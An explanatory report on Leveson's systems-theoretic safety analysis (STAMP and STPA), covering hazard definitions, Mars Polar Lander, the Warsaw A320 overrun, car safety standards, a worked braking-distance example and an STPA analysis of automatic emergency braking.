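# Systems-theoretic safety analysis of AI and autonomous systems: hazardous states, component requirements and testing

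## What is systems-theoretic safety analysis?

Systems-theoretic safety analysis is a family of engineering methods for working out how a system could cause harm and what its parts must do to prevent it. The system may be an aircraft, a chemical plant or a self-driving car, and the analysis covers the people and organisations that run it as well as the machinery. These methods are based on the observation that harm often results from how parts interact, sometimes while every part is working as designed.

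Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the approach in a series of papers and books. She argued in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that engineers had built their accident models for fairly simple systems in which a physical device broke, and that those models explain software and human decisions poorly. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out the theory at length. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), explains how to apply it.

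### Reliability and safety

Leveson strictly distinguishes reliability from safety, though in ordinary speech they mean much the same thing. Reliability is the probability that something will keep meeting its specified requirements for a given time under given conditions, and a failure is when it does not perform its intended function. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned event that results in an unacceptable loss, such as a death, a wrecked machine or a failed mission.

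Reliability depends on whether a system behaves as specified or assumed, while safety depends on the actual outcome. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it consistently makes its product while leaking toxins over the neighbours. A system can also be unreliable but safe. A fail-safe device may break often without hurting anyone, because it breaks into a harmless state. An operator who averts an accident by ignoring a bad procedure has acted safely but, in the strict sense, unreliably.

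Improving one of these two properties can even worsen the other. In an example from *Engineering a Safer World*, engineers strengthen a pressure tank so that it bursts less often, but when it does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements but their interaction causes a loss. Her standard example of the second kind involves a spacecraft.

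### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999. Radio contact ended as planned on 3 December, just before the craft entered the Martian atmosphere, but never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

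The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal of contact. In most tests this signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always register as a landing, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would.

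The software stored that result. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it began to act on the touchdown data. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the false signal had ended. But the stored value was still "touchdown", because no code had reset it. The engines would have shut off at once, and the lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 20 metres per second.

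The project had left out descent telemetry to save money, so the board could not confirm this sequence, but it had little doubt about the probable cause. Good physical evidence supports this explanation. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Mars-like temperatures, and both times the sensors gave a false signal long enough to shut the engines down.

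According to Leveson, the fault lay in the design of the whole system, and no individual part failed. The sensor noise was normal for sensors of that kind, and the software met its specification.

The system-level requirements did prohibit any use of the touchdown data until the craft was near the surface, but engineers left that sentence out when they wrote the software specification. The software therefore met the specification its programmers worked from, but not the system-level requirements. Even the original sentence did not mention the false signals it was meant to guard against. Still, a more dependable computer or a backup would not have helped, because either would have run the same instructions and cut the engines at the same moment.

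Testing nearly caught the error. The team tried the software with a sensor stuck "on", and it handled this correctly. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. Technicians rewired the sensors and checked them by pushing up on the footpads, but did not repeat the unfolding. The flaw was discovered when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

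### What the older methods assume

Engineers have long analyzed complicated machines by studying each part separately and then combining the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works for finding a machine's weight. It works for safety only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on one another, and if their interactions can be examined two at a time.

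Three analyses in this tradition recur in this report. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components one by one and consider how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards, through "and" and "or" branches, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider what would happen if a process condition, such as flow or pressure, deviated from what the designers intended.

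These methods suit machinery that wears out, because wear is random enough for engineers to assign it a probability. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs, Mars Polar Lander's code would have made the same mistake on every descent.

Leveson and Thomas write that analysis by decomposition cannot identify causes such as flawed software requirements. "Cannot" seems too strong. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree for the coming landing of Mars Polar Lander. JPL records that the tree included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the software's design and testing, which left the engineers with no concerns. They had used an old method to identify the right event before the landing, but then accepted a wrong answer about it. The tree did not lead anyone to the sentence missing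 from the software specification.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Analysts can build methods on these assumptions.

STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the whole system and arises from relations among its parts. For example, the safety of an airspace depends on the distances between aeroplanes, so it can't be determined by inspecting a single aeroplane. If each airline chose its routes and flight times independently, the busy airspace over Chicago would be dangerous even if every airline were well run. Air traffic control exists to keep aeroplanes safely apart.

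Somebody or something therefore has to keep the whole system within limits, which STAMP calls constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and pressure in an offshore well must stay below a safe level. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of these constraints. When enforcement lapses, the system can drift into a hazard, which is roughly a state that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A broken part is one of several ways a constraint can be violated. Interlocks and backup equipment help enforce constraints, and so do maintenance routines, regulation, insurance and workplace culture.

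Enforcement works through a control loop. A controller, which may be a computer, a pilot or a government agency, issues commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about their effect. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its current set of assumptions about the process. Many accidents that involve software or human decisions occur when the process model no longer matches reality.

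Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, include the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw. Its thrust reversers slowed it on the runway by redirecting the engines' thrust. Because reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, the software blocked it until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel rotation speed showed that the plane had landed. The runway was very wet, so the wheels skimmed over the water and those signs did not appear. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software rejected the command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

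Set beside Mars Polar Lander, the Warsaw accident is almost its mirror image.

| Part of the loop | Warsaw A320 | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Thrust-reverser software | Descent software |
| Controlled process | Aircraft slowing on the runway | Lander descending under power |
| Feedback | Weight on wheels, wheel speed | Leg sensors, radar altitude |
| Process model | Still in the air (wrong) | Already on the ground (wrong) |
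| Result | Reverse thrust withheld | Engines shut off |

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI, lists four conditions for the control loop to work. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe the process's state, and an adequate model of the process. Both pieces of software in the table had the power to act, but misleading feedback left each with a wrong model.

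Control loops also form a hierarchy, in which managers control engineers and regulators control firms, and feedback can fail at those levels too. A component test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals from Mars Polar Lander's legs. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering that result, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. According to JPL, much of the development staff was working 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas each depended on a single person.

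Analysts use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to trace past losses and near misses back through layers like these. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same model during development. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some context and for the reasons a controller might give them, so that designers can change the system before a loss occurs.

### Why learned components make the problem harder

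Before a safety-critical system goes into service, engineers check whether it meets its specification (verification) and whether it suits its purpose (validation). Mars Polar Lander's touchdown code could have passed verification against the software specification and still been wrong for landing on Mars.

Both checks are harder for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. An example is the model that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera images. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of the written description of what an ordinary component must do. No data set can hold every possible camera image combined with every possible laser-range reading, so this kind of specification "will always be incomplete".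 For inputs that fall between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs call for similar outputs. It is also unclear how to state formally, for a large vision model, what it means for an image to contain a car, so verification has to rely on testing.

The gap affects what reliability means. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is then acceptable. Investigators of Mars Polar Lander could find the missing requirement by comparing two documents, but for a pedestrian detector there may be no written requirement to find.

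A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows that a system can be unsafe without failing in the strict sense. A Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. As Dobbe recounts, US accident investigators found that the car's control system could not identify a crossing truck and was never designed to, so by the strict definition it did not fail. The investigators also faulted a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long stretches, which is a flaw in the interaction between driver and car.

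A common safeguard is to restrict a system to its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant to work in, such as motorways by day in good weather. Ideally the system detects when it has left that domain and refuses to operate. But the detector may depend on a learned vision model that also makes errors. Roads are also what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle appear even within the permitted conditions. Developers can hold back some unusual examples to test whether a system detects novelty, but they cannot check before deployment whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar ones it will encounter in use.

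Existing practice fits all this badly. The main standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, were developed around faults and written specifications. The newer ISO 21448 does cover harm without failure, as when a car works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Many standards for safety-related systems still do not address machine learning directly, and some forbid certain uses of it. The National Academies also report minimal contact between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers.

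The Academies count an error rate of 5 percent as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, while safety-critical practice expects failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per picture, the second is normally per hour of operation, and a car sees the same obstacle in many pictures. Even so, the Academies conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap.

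Sources disagree about what safety means. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk, the combined frequency and severity of harm, falls below a level that society tolerates. Leveson distrusts calculations of risk for software and new technology. She cites two unnamed evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude.

The two sides are closer on what to do about an imperfect detector. The National Academies accept that learned perception will never be perfect and ask designers to plan for its errors. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until the system can. Engineers can write down and check this rule for the whole vehicle even though they have no complete specification for the detector.

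## What makes a system state hazardous?

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. An example is a car travelling too close to the one in front to stop in time. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which an icy road, a frayed cable and a careless driver are all hazards. Under the definition, the ice is part of the environment, the cable is a component, and the carelessness is a possible cause, though any of them could help bring about a hazardous state.

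### State, environment and loss

Engineers describe a system's state by listing the properties that matter at a given moment. For an airport, these could include where each aircraft is and whether it is loading, taxiing or taking off. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to state hazards as system states because a narrower statement narrows the search for causes. Brake failure, for example, is only one way for one component to go wrong. Analysts who list it as the hazard can easily miss other reasons a car might get too close to the vehicle ahead, such as a distracted driver, software that misreads the road, or a specified following distance that is too short.

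The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it. Analysts assume worst-case environmental conditions so that they don't judge a system safe when it was only lucky. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud, the release is a hazard even if the wind carries the cloud away from people, because a different wind could have carried it into a town. "Will lead to a loss" therefore means that a hazard leads to a loss in at least one possible environment, though it need not do so every time it occurs.

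A loss is anything that stakeholders refuse to accept, and their choice of losses affects which states count as hazardous. Leveson and Thomas's sample list of hazards for a nuclear power station includes "reactor shut down", because the operator then loses electricity generation. For someone worried only about radiation, a shut-down reactor is usually the goal.

Leveson and Thomas also require that a hazard be a state the designers never want. Without this condition, "aircraft in flight" would seem to qualify, because a plane in the air could crash if the weather were bad enough. The condition excludes it because planes have to fly to be of any use.

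### Writing a hazard down

The STPA Handbook's template for a hazard has three parts: the system, the unsafe condition, and the losses that may follow. The handbook recommends keeping to about seven to ten hazards, because a long list is hard to review and hard to check for gaps. Analysts can split a broad hazard later. For example, they can divide "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into insufficient deceleration on landing, steering off the taxiway, and several others.

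The table applies their tests to four poor candidates. The first three are their own examples, and the fourth follows from what they write about nuclear plants.

| Poor candidate | What is wrong with it | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Names a component and a cause | Vehicle does not maintain safe distance from nearby objects |
| Aircraft experiences unsafe flight | "Unsafe" is the word that needs explaining | Aircraft violate minimum separation standards |
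| Aircraft in flight | The system must be in this state to do its job | Loss of aircraft control |
| Wind blows towards the town | Nobody at the plant can control it | Plant releases radioactive material |

Analysts can turn a well-defined hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards, the constraint is that aircraft must satisfy them. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. If two aircraft do come too close, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

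The "better version" in the first row comes from their own list of car hazards, but it doesn't quite meet their own rule, because "safe distance" is as vague as "unsafe flight" until someone specifies it in metres. The aircraft constraints in Leveson's 2018 slides, *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, have similar gaps. One requires braking to take effect within "TBD seconds", meaning engineers have yet to determine the figure. For a car, school physics can supply it, as the worked example below shows.

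### Where the system ends

Analysts have to choose the boundary between a system and its environment, because nothing in the physical world marks it. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that designers have some control over, since engineers can do nothing about a hazard they cannot influence. For example, the number of deaths after a nuclear accident depends on the release of radioactive material, the wind, and how many people live nearby. The plant's engineers can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A government choosing a site could draw the boundary more widely to include the distance to the nearest town, and "plant stands too close to a town" would then be a legitimate hazard.

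Engineers face similar choices about where to draw the system boundary for cars. A carmaker has to treat a wet road as part of the environment, but a road authority can drain it or lower the speed limit. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) notes that in automated valet parking, the car and the garage may share the work of detecting objects and planning routes. If engineers draw the boundary around the car alone, they may overlook garage equipment that does part of the driving.

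Some properties, such as the gap between a car and a pedestrian, depend on both the system and its environment. Analysts can still count the gap as part of the car's state, because the car can change it.

### How the main standards define a hazard

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, defines a hazard much more narrowly, as a "potential source of harm" caused by malfunctioning behaviour, where harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. The Korean-language glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces the English text of this definition. The narrowness is deliberate, since a note to the definition gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning. The standard's vocabulary part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also excludes dangers such as fire, electric shock and toxicity unless a malfunction directly causes them.

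ISO 21448 drops ISO 26262's assumption that a car is safe when it does what its designers intended. Its definition of a hazard replaces the word "malfunctioning" in the older definition with "hazardous". The standard therefore covers a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the following distance, and an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a motorway. The new wording is somewhat circular because it defines a hazard in terms of hazardous behaviour.

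SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes the definition of a hazard from the US military's standard, MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is any real or potential condition that "could lead to" an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. "Could lead to" is close to what Leveson and Thomas mean by a loss in the worst case. But the definition covers any condition, so a frayed cable may qualify. The standard itself, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), separately defines a causal factor as a mechanism that triggers a hazard. This helps distinguish causes from hazards, but the quoted definition still lets an analyst list a broken part as the hazard.

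| Definition | What a hazard is | Causes it covers | Losses it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson and Thomas | A state of the whole system | Any | Whatever stakeholders name |
| ISO 26262 | A source of harm | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Injury or damage to health |
| ISO 21448 | A source of harm | Gaps in the specification, limits of performance, foreseeable misuse | Injury or damage to health |
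| MIL-STD-882E | A condition | Any | Death, injury, illness, damage to property or the environment |

Which car safety standard applies depends on the cause of the danger. Suppose a car is too close to the one in front. If its radar has broken, ISO 26262 applies. If the radar works but cannot detect the other car through spray, ISO 21448 applies, and if someone has hacked the car, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. Leveson and Thomas would treat all three as causes of the same hazard.

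The division has some merit, because a company can show that it has complied with a standard of limited scope, and a broken radar needs different remedies from one whose range is too short. But when separate teams apply separate standards, they can miss a combination of causes. A definition based on malfunction would also have excluded the Warsaw landing described earlier, because the software was working as its designers intended when it withheld reverse thrust.

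### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind an obstacle that may stop instantly, such as a truck about to hit something. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

- **Before the brakes act:** 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- **While braking:** 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres
- **Total:** 43.3 metres

The car needs 43.3 metres to stop, and the truck is 40 metres ahead. This state is hazardous because the car will hit the truck at about 6 m/s if the truck halts now. It is hazardous even though nothing has failed or been hit, and nothing will be hit if the truck keeps moving.

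At 10 m/s the car needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres to stop. Halving the speed cuts the distance by more than two thirds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Whether the car is too close to the truck therefore depends on its speed as well as the distance between them, and a car 40 metres behind the truck can leave the hazardous state by slowing to 19 m/s.

Whether a state is hazardous depends on more than speed and distance. If the brakes are already on, there is no reaction delay left and the car needs only 33.3 metres to stop, so the same car at the same speed and distance is not in a hazardous state. If the road is so slippery that the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the total stopping distance rises to 76.7 metres. The calculation also assumes that there is no room to steer around the truck.

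Engineers can use the same arithmetic to work out how early the car must detect an obstacle, which is the start of a requirement for its perception system.

### Hazards as sets of states

Leveson and Thomas do not state their definition mathematically, but *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) already describes STPA as distinguishing loss states, hazard states in which no loss has yet occurred, and safe states. The formal version below is a reconstruction that goes further than these sources.

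Let X be the set of all states the system could be in. For the car, with its brakes not yet on, each state is a pair of numbers: the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Let L be the states in which a loss has occurred, which here means that the car has hit the obstacle. Let E be the set of things the environment might do, such as "the truck stops dead and the road stays dry". Finally, let u stand for a way in which the system's controllers could respond, such as braking fully as soon as the sensors report an obstacle. The hazardous states are then:

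H = { x in X : for every u, some e in E takes the system from x into L }

In words, a state is hazardous if no response can guarantee that the system escapes a loss. For the car this works out as:

H = { (d, v) : d < 0.5v + v²/12 }

Let R be the set of reachable states, meaning every state the system as built could enter from a permitted starting point, whatever the environment does within E. The system is safe if R and H share no states.

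In theory, keeping a system out of H is equivalent to keeping it out of L, because if a system can enter H, some environment will take it on into L, and any system in L is also in H. In practice the choice matters a great deal, because the environment is rarely at its worst. A driver can tailgate for years without a crash, and the record would show no losses even though the car was often in a hazardous state. An engineer who looks for H can detect the hazard before anyone is hurt.

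In the definition, "will lead to a loss" could mean "whatever the controllers do" or "given the controllers the system has". The formula uses the first meaning. For example, for about a minute before Mars Polar Lander's engines would have shut off, its software held a false record of touchdown. With that software, the lander was already bound to crash. But a better program could have cleared the record and landed safely, so according to the formula the lander became hazardous only when the engines stopped.

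The hazards analysts write down are often larger than H. For example, Leveson and Thomas ask for measures to prevent a collision after two aircraft have violated minimum separation, and such measures would be pointless if a collision were already certain. Separation standards include a margin that gives people and machines time to recover.

Engineers can calculate sets like these with reachability analysis, which computes every state that a mathematical model of a system can enter. They can also run the calculation backwards from L to find the states from which a loss is unavoidable. For the car, this takes one line of algebra. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, so engineers usually use an approximation that overestimates the set of reachable states.

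Roboticists have a closely related concept, the inevitable collision state, in which a robot will hit something whatever it does. They often compute it for a single prediction of how the obstacles will move. The car at 40 metres is in a hazardous state because the truck might stop, but it is not in an inevitable collision state if the prediction is that the truck will keep going.

STPA does not include calculations of this kind. Leveson and Thomas state that a computer cannot run their model of who controls what. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, consider this a weakness. They studied driverless haulers at a quarry, where a human operator can take over a single hauler by remote control. If the fleet software releases a hauler when no operator has asked for it, the hauler may move with nobody in charge.

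They found that scenario with ordinary STPA. But they argue that the method can miss dangerous combinations of commands because it examines one command at a time, and that it gives analysts no way to check whether a machine can still reach a safe state. They propose adding Petri nets, diagrams that track which combinations of states a group of machines can enter. They also write that STPA suits "static monolithic systems". That seems too harsh, since they applied it to a fleet of vehicles and got useful results, but they are right that it can't show whether a safe state is still reachable.

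### How bad is the worst case?

If the environment could do anything, every state would be hazardous. A boulder could land in front of a car at any distance, and a truck could hit a parked car. Leveson and Thomas refer to "a particular set" of worst-case conditions, so they presumably do not mean everything imaginable, but they give no rule for choosing the set.

The assumption about how the obstacle moves can matter more than anything else in the analysis. The figure of 43.3 metres assumes that the obstacle stops dead. If it is instead a car also travelling at 20 m/s that can brake no harder than 6 m/s², it will travel at least 33.3 metres before it stops, so the car behind needs a gap of only 10 metres. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 18.3 metres. A gap of 40 metres is therefore more than enough in both of these cases, but hazardous if the obstacle stops dead.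 Drivers often learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at this speed, so a good deal of careful driving is hazardous under the strictest assumption.

Standards give some guidance on which conditions an analysis should cover. ISO 21448 includes "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a driver-assistance system is steering, but excludes deliberate abuse. Designers can also reduce the number of conditions to consider by restricting a vehicle to its operational design domain.

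No limit of this kind is certain to hold, and Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that some risk will always remain on the open road. They want companies to monitor vehicles in service for evidence that their assumptions were wrong and, in severe cases, to take the whole fleet off the road until they have fixed the problem. Companies can do this only if someone has written down what the designers assumed could happen in the system's environment. Without that record, a claim that the system stays out of hazardous states means little.

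### Degrees of hazard

A state is either in the hazardous set or outside it, which can look arbitrary near the boundary. The car in the example would hit a stopped truck at 2 m/s if the gap were 43 metres, perhaps denting a bumper, and at nearly 17 m/s if the gap were 20 metres. The definition classifies both states simply as hazardous.

Other approaches grade hazards as part of the method. Under ISO 26262, engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights failing on a winding country road at night. Engineers then rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could avert harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, on a scale from A to D. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, part of a guide to US defence purchasing, describes a similar step in MIL-STD-882E,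 where analysts give each possible mishap a severity category and a probability level.

Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the losses. They link each hazard to the losses it can cause, so the ranking also applies to hazards. This would put a hazard that can kill above one that can only delay a flight, but it would not distinguish the 43-metre gap from the 20-metre one. They also write about systems that move towards "states of higher risk", which makes sense only if risk comes in degrees.

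A sharp line between safe and hazardous states is practical to check. A car's computer can test many times a second whether the gap ahead is large enough, without estimating how often trucks stop suddenly. But the line is of little help to a manager who has money to fix only one of two hazards, because it doesn't rank them.

Analysts could label each state with the worst loss that remains possible under the best available response, though this goes beyond what Leveson and Thomas propose. For the car, the label would be the speed of impact, which is 2 m/s at 43 metres and 17 m/s at 20 metres. The label is still based on the worst-case environment and needs no probabilities, but it shows which states are worse.

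### Slow drift

Some dangers build up over years. Leveson and Thomas describe a tank in which moisture corrodes the metal until normal operating pressure bursts it. The definition can cover this case if analysts include the wall's thickness in the state. The hazard is then a wall too thin for the highest pressure the tank may have to hold.

It is harder to say when the hazard begins. If nobody ever maintains the tank, it will eventually burst, so one could call it hazardous from the day it enters service. If a state is hazardous only when nobody can still prevent a loss, the tank becomes hazardous once it is too late to repair it or release the pressure. A plant manager needs a warning somewhere between these two points. Leveson and Thomas deal with this separately, through leading indicators, which are signs that risk is increasing before the system reaches a hazard. The 60-hour weeks at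 the Mars Polar Lander project could have served as one, because overwork made mistakes more likely even though it was not a hazardous state of the spacecraft.

The environment can also change over time. If a town grows up around a chemical plant that was once remote, a leak that would have threatened only the staff now threatens thousands of people, even though the plant is the same. Analysts will miss this if they never revisit their assumptions about the environment.

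### Harms such as discrimination

Stakeholders can name any loss, including discrimination. Zhou and Chen list loss of fairness among the losses that STPA can address, and they apply their own STPA-based approach to an AI system that shortlists job applicants. ISO 26262 could not cover such a case because it is limited to physical harm. Nolte and colleagues point out that some broader definitions also include harm to things that stakeholders value.

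This loss is easy to name, but the hazard is hard to write down. "System shortlists applicants unfairly" has the same flaw as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight". A usable version would need a measurable condition, such as equally qualified women reaching the shortlist less than 90 percent as often as men. People disagree about which comparison to make and where to set the limit. A single decision can't show whether the condition holds, so someone has to keep and check records of many decisions.

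By the time a pattern shows up in those records, some applicants have already lost their chance of an interview. The hazard and the loss then almost coincide, which leaves no time to step in. One solution is to define the hazard earlier, as a biased shortlist that no recruiter has acted on yet. This state is hazardous because a recruiter who accepts the shortlist unchanged will turn it into a loss. Loss of human control over an AI system poses a similar problem, since analysts need a measurable state that comes before the loss.

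The outcome also depends on who chooses the losses. Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define them. Job applicants are none of these, so a recruitment company could follow the method correctly and never list discrimination as a loss, unless the law or a client required it.

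## How does the analysis trace paths to a hazardous state?

STPA has four steps. Analysts write down the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then identify loss scenarios.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) takes over a car's brakes when its sensors show that a collision is close. It is a good example because the system is small and two teams have published analyses of it. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) covers a car that still has a human driver. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) covers a "Level 4" car, which drives itself without relying on a driver in the conditions it was designed for.

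### Losses and hazards

Gautham and colleagues list three losses: death or injury in a collision, damage to the car or other property, and loss of reputation. They connect these losses to two main hazards. The car may be too close to what they call the most important object, which is often the car in front but could be a pedestrian who steps into the road. The car may also be travelling at an inappropriate speed.

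Sharma and colleagues began by sorting accidents into kinds. They first separated moving objects from stationary ones, then considered a dustbin that the wind could roll into the road, and settled on "mobile" for anything that can move. They also included passenger injuries without a collision, so one of their hazards is exposing occupants to excessive g-forces, which braking can cause. Analysts who listed only collisions with things ahead would largely miss the danger of a car that often brakes hard unnecessarily.

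The team also recorded its assumptions. One is that the braking system always has a prediction of where nearby objects are heading. Others exclude worn tyres and badly maintained sensors, which kept the analysis manageable. But worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance, so someone else has to address them.

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Leveson and Thomas place controllers with more authority higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. The diagram shows functions rather than physical parts such as wires or circuit boards. A command arrow means only that one part can send a command to another, not that it will send one or that the other will obey.

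The diagram by Gautham and colleagues places the driver above two controllers that act on the same car. The AEB controller can command full braking or either of two levels of partial braking. It also sends a status number to the speed controller, which should release the throttle whenever that number is not zero.

People still control a driverless car from elsewhere. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* describes one arrangement, in which the car sends sensor data over the mobile phone network to a remote operator, who has to understand the scene and send back control signals. The link adds delays, can drop out, and gives the operator a poorer sense of the surroundings than a driver would have. The company that runs the cars also controls them, but less directly. Leveson and Thomas count managers' priorities and airlines' operating procedures as forms of control,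 and a car company's staffing decisions belong in the same category.

The table adds these two levels to the braking loop. The bottom two rows follow the published analysis, and the top two are an illustration.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Operating procedures, staffing, software updates, limits on where cars may drive | Incident reports, fleet records, operators' workload |
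| Remote operator | Stop, proceed, steer | Video and sensor data, fault messages |
| Speed controller | Apply or release throttle | Car's speed, AEB status |
| AEB controller | Partial or full braking, AEB status | Distance and relative speed of the most important object |

Analysts can work out the last column from each controller's responsibilities. Suppose the remote operator has to stop the car if the AEB controller malfunctions. Video of an empty road will not show the operator that it has malfunctioned, so the car has to send a fault message. If the diagram has no arrow for this message, the analysts have found a flaw before reaching the third step.

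Handing control to a remote operator requires its own commands. At the quarry that Baumgart and Punnekkat studied, the operator requests a hauler from the fleet software, the software grants or rejects the request, and the hauler receives a further message to accept remote control. Baumgart and Punnekkat examined each message as a possible unsafe command.

It is hard to know how much detail to include in the diagram. Sharma and colleagues drew several versions and concluded that a generic loop was enough at this stage. In *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) recommends adding detail only to the parts under study. Leveson and Thomas add sensors and actuators in the fourth step, but Berger leaves this addition out, considering it impractical so late in the work. For an automated car, leaving it out seems a mistake unless the diagram already shows the sensors,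 because many of the car's problems begin with what it detects and when.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For each command in the control structure, analysts look for contexts in which it could be unsafe in any of four ways. The entries below paraphrase the two AEB analyses.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Source |
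|---|---|---|
| Not given | AEB does not brake when the car is closer to an object than the distance at which emergency braking must begin | Sharma and colleagues |
| Given | AEB brakes when no collision is imminent and the nearest important object is at a safe distance | Gautham and colleagues |
| Wrong time or order | AEB brakes late, when the distance is already less than the safe distance | Gautham and colleagues |
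| Stopped too soon or applied too long | AEB stops braking too soon while a collision is imminent | Gautham and colleagues |

The last category applies only to commands that have a duration. If the controller sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, analysts record braking that ends too soon as a "stop braking" command given too early.

Leveson and Thomas want each entry to have five parts. For a missing brake command they could be:

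- **Source:** the AEB controller
- **Type:** does not provide
- **Control action:** the full braking command
- **Context:** when an object in the car's path is about to come within stopping distance
- **Linked hazard:** car too close to an object ahead

Whether a command is unsafe depends mainly on the context, since engineers would leave out of the design any command that was unsafe in every context. For example, full braking is right when a child runs into the road, but unsafe when the motorway ahead is clear and a truck is close behind.

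The context must also describe the real situation, regardless of what the controller's process model contains. Gautham and colleagues break this rule in their first entry, where AEB does not brake although an object is approaching "and AEB detects an imminent collision". They turn this into a constraint that AEB must brake when it detects an imminent collision, which a car that never detected anything would satisfy. The equivalent entry by Sharma and colleagues refers to the actual distance, so it also covers a car that fails to detect the object.

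Analysts sometimes disagree about which category an entry belongs in. Gautham and colleagues put braking too weakly under "not given", while Leveson and Thomas put it under "given", along with braking too strongly or in the wrong direction. The choice matters little as long as the analysts record the entry. Leveson and Thomas also describe the four categories as provably complete, which is plausible because a command is either given or withheld, and a given command can only have the wrong content, timing or duration. A list of entries can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of the contexts themselves.

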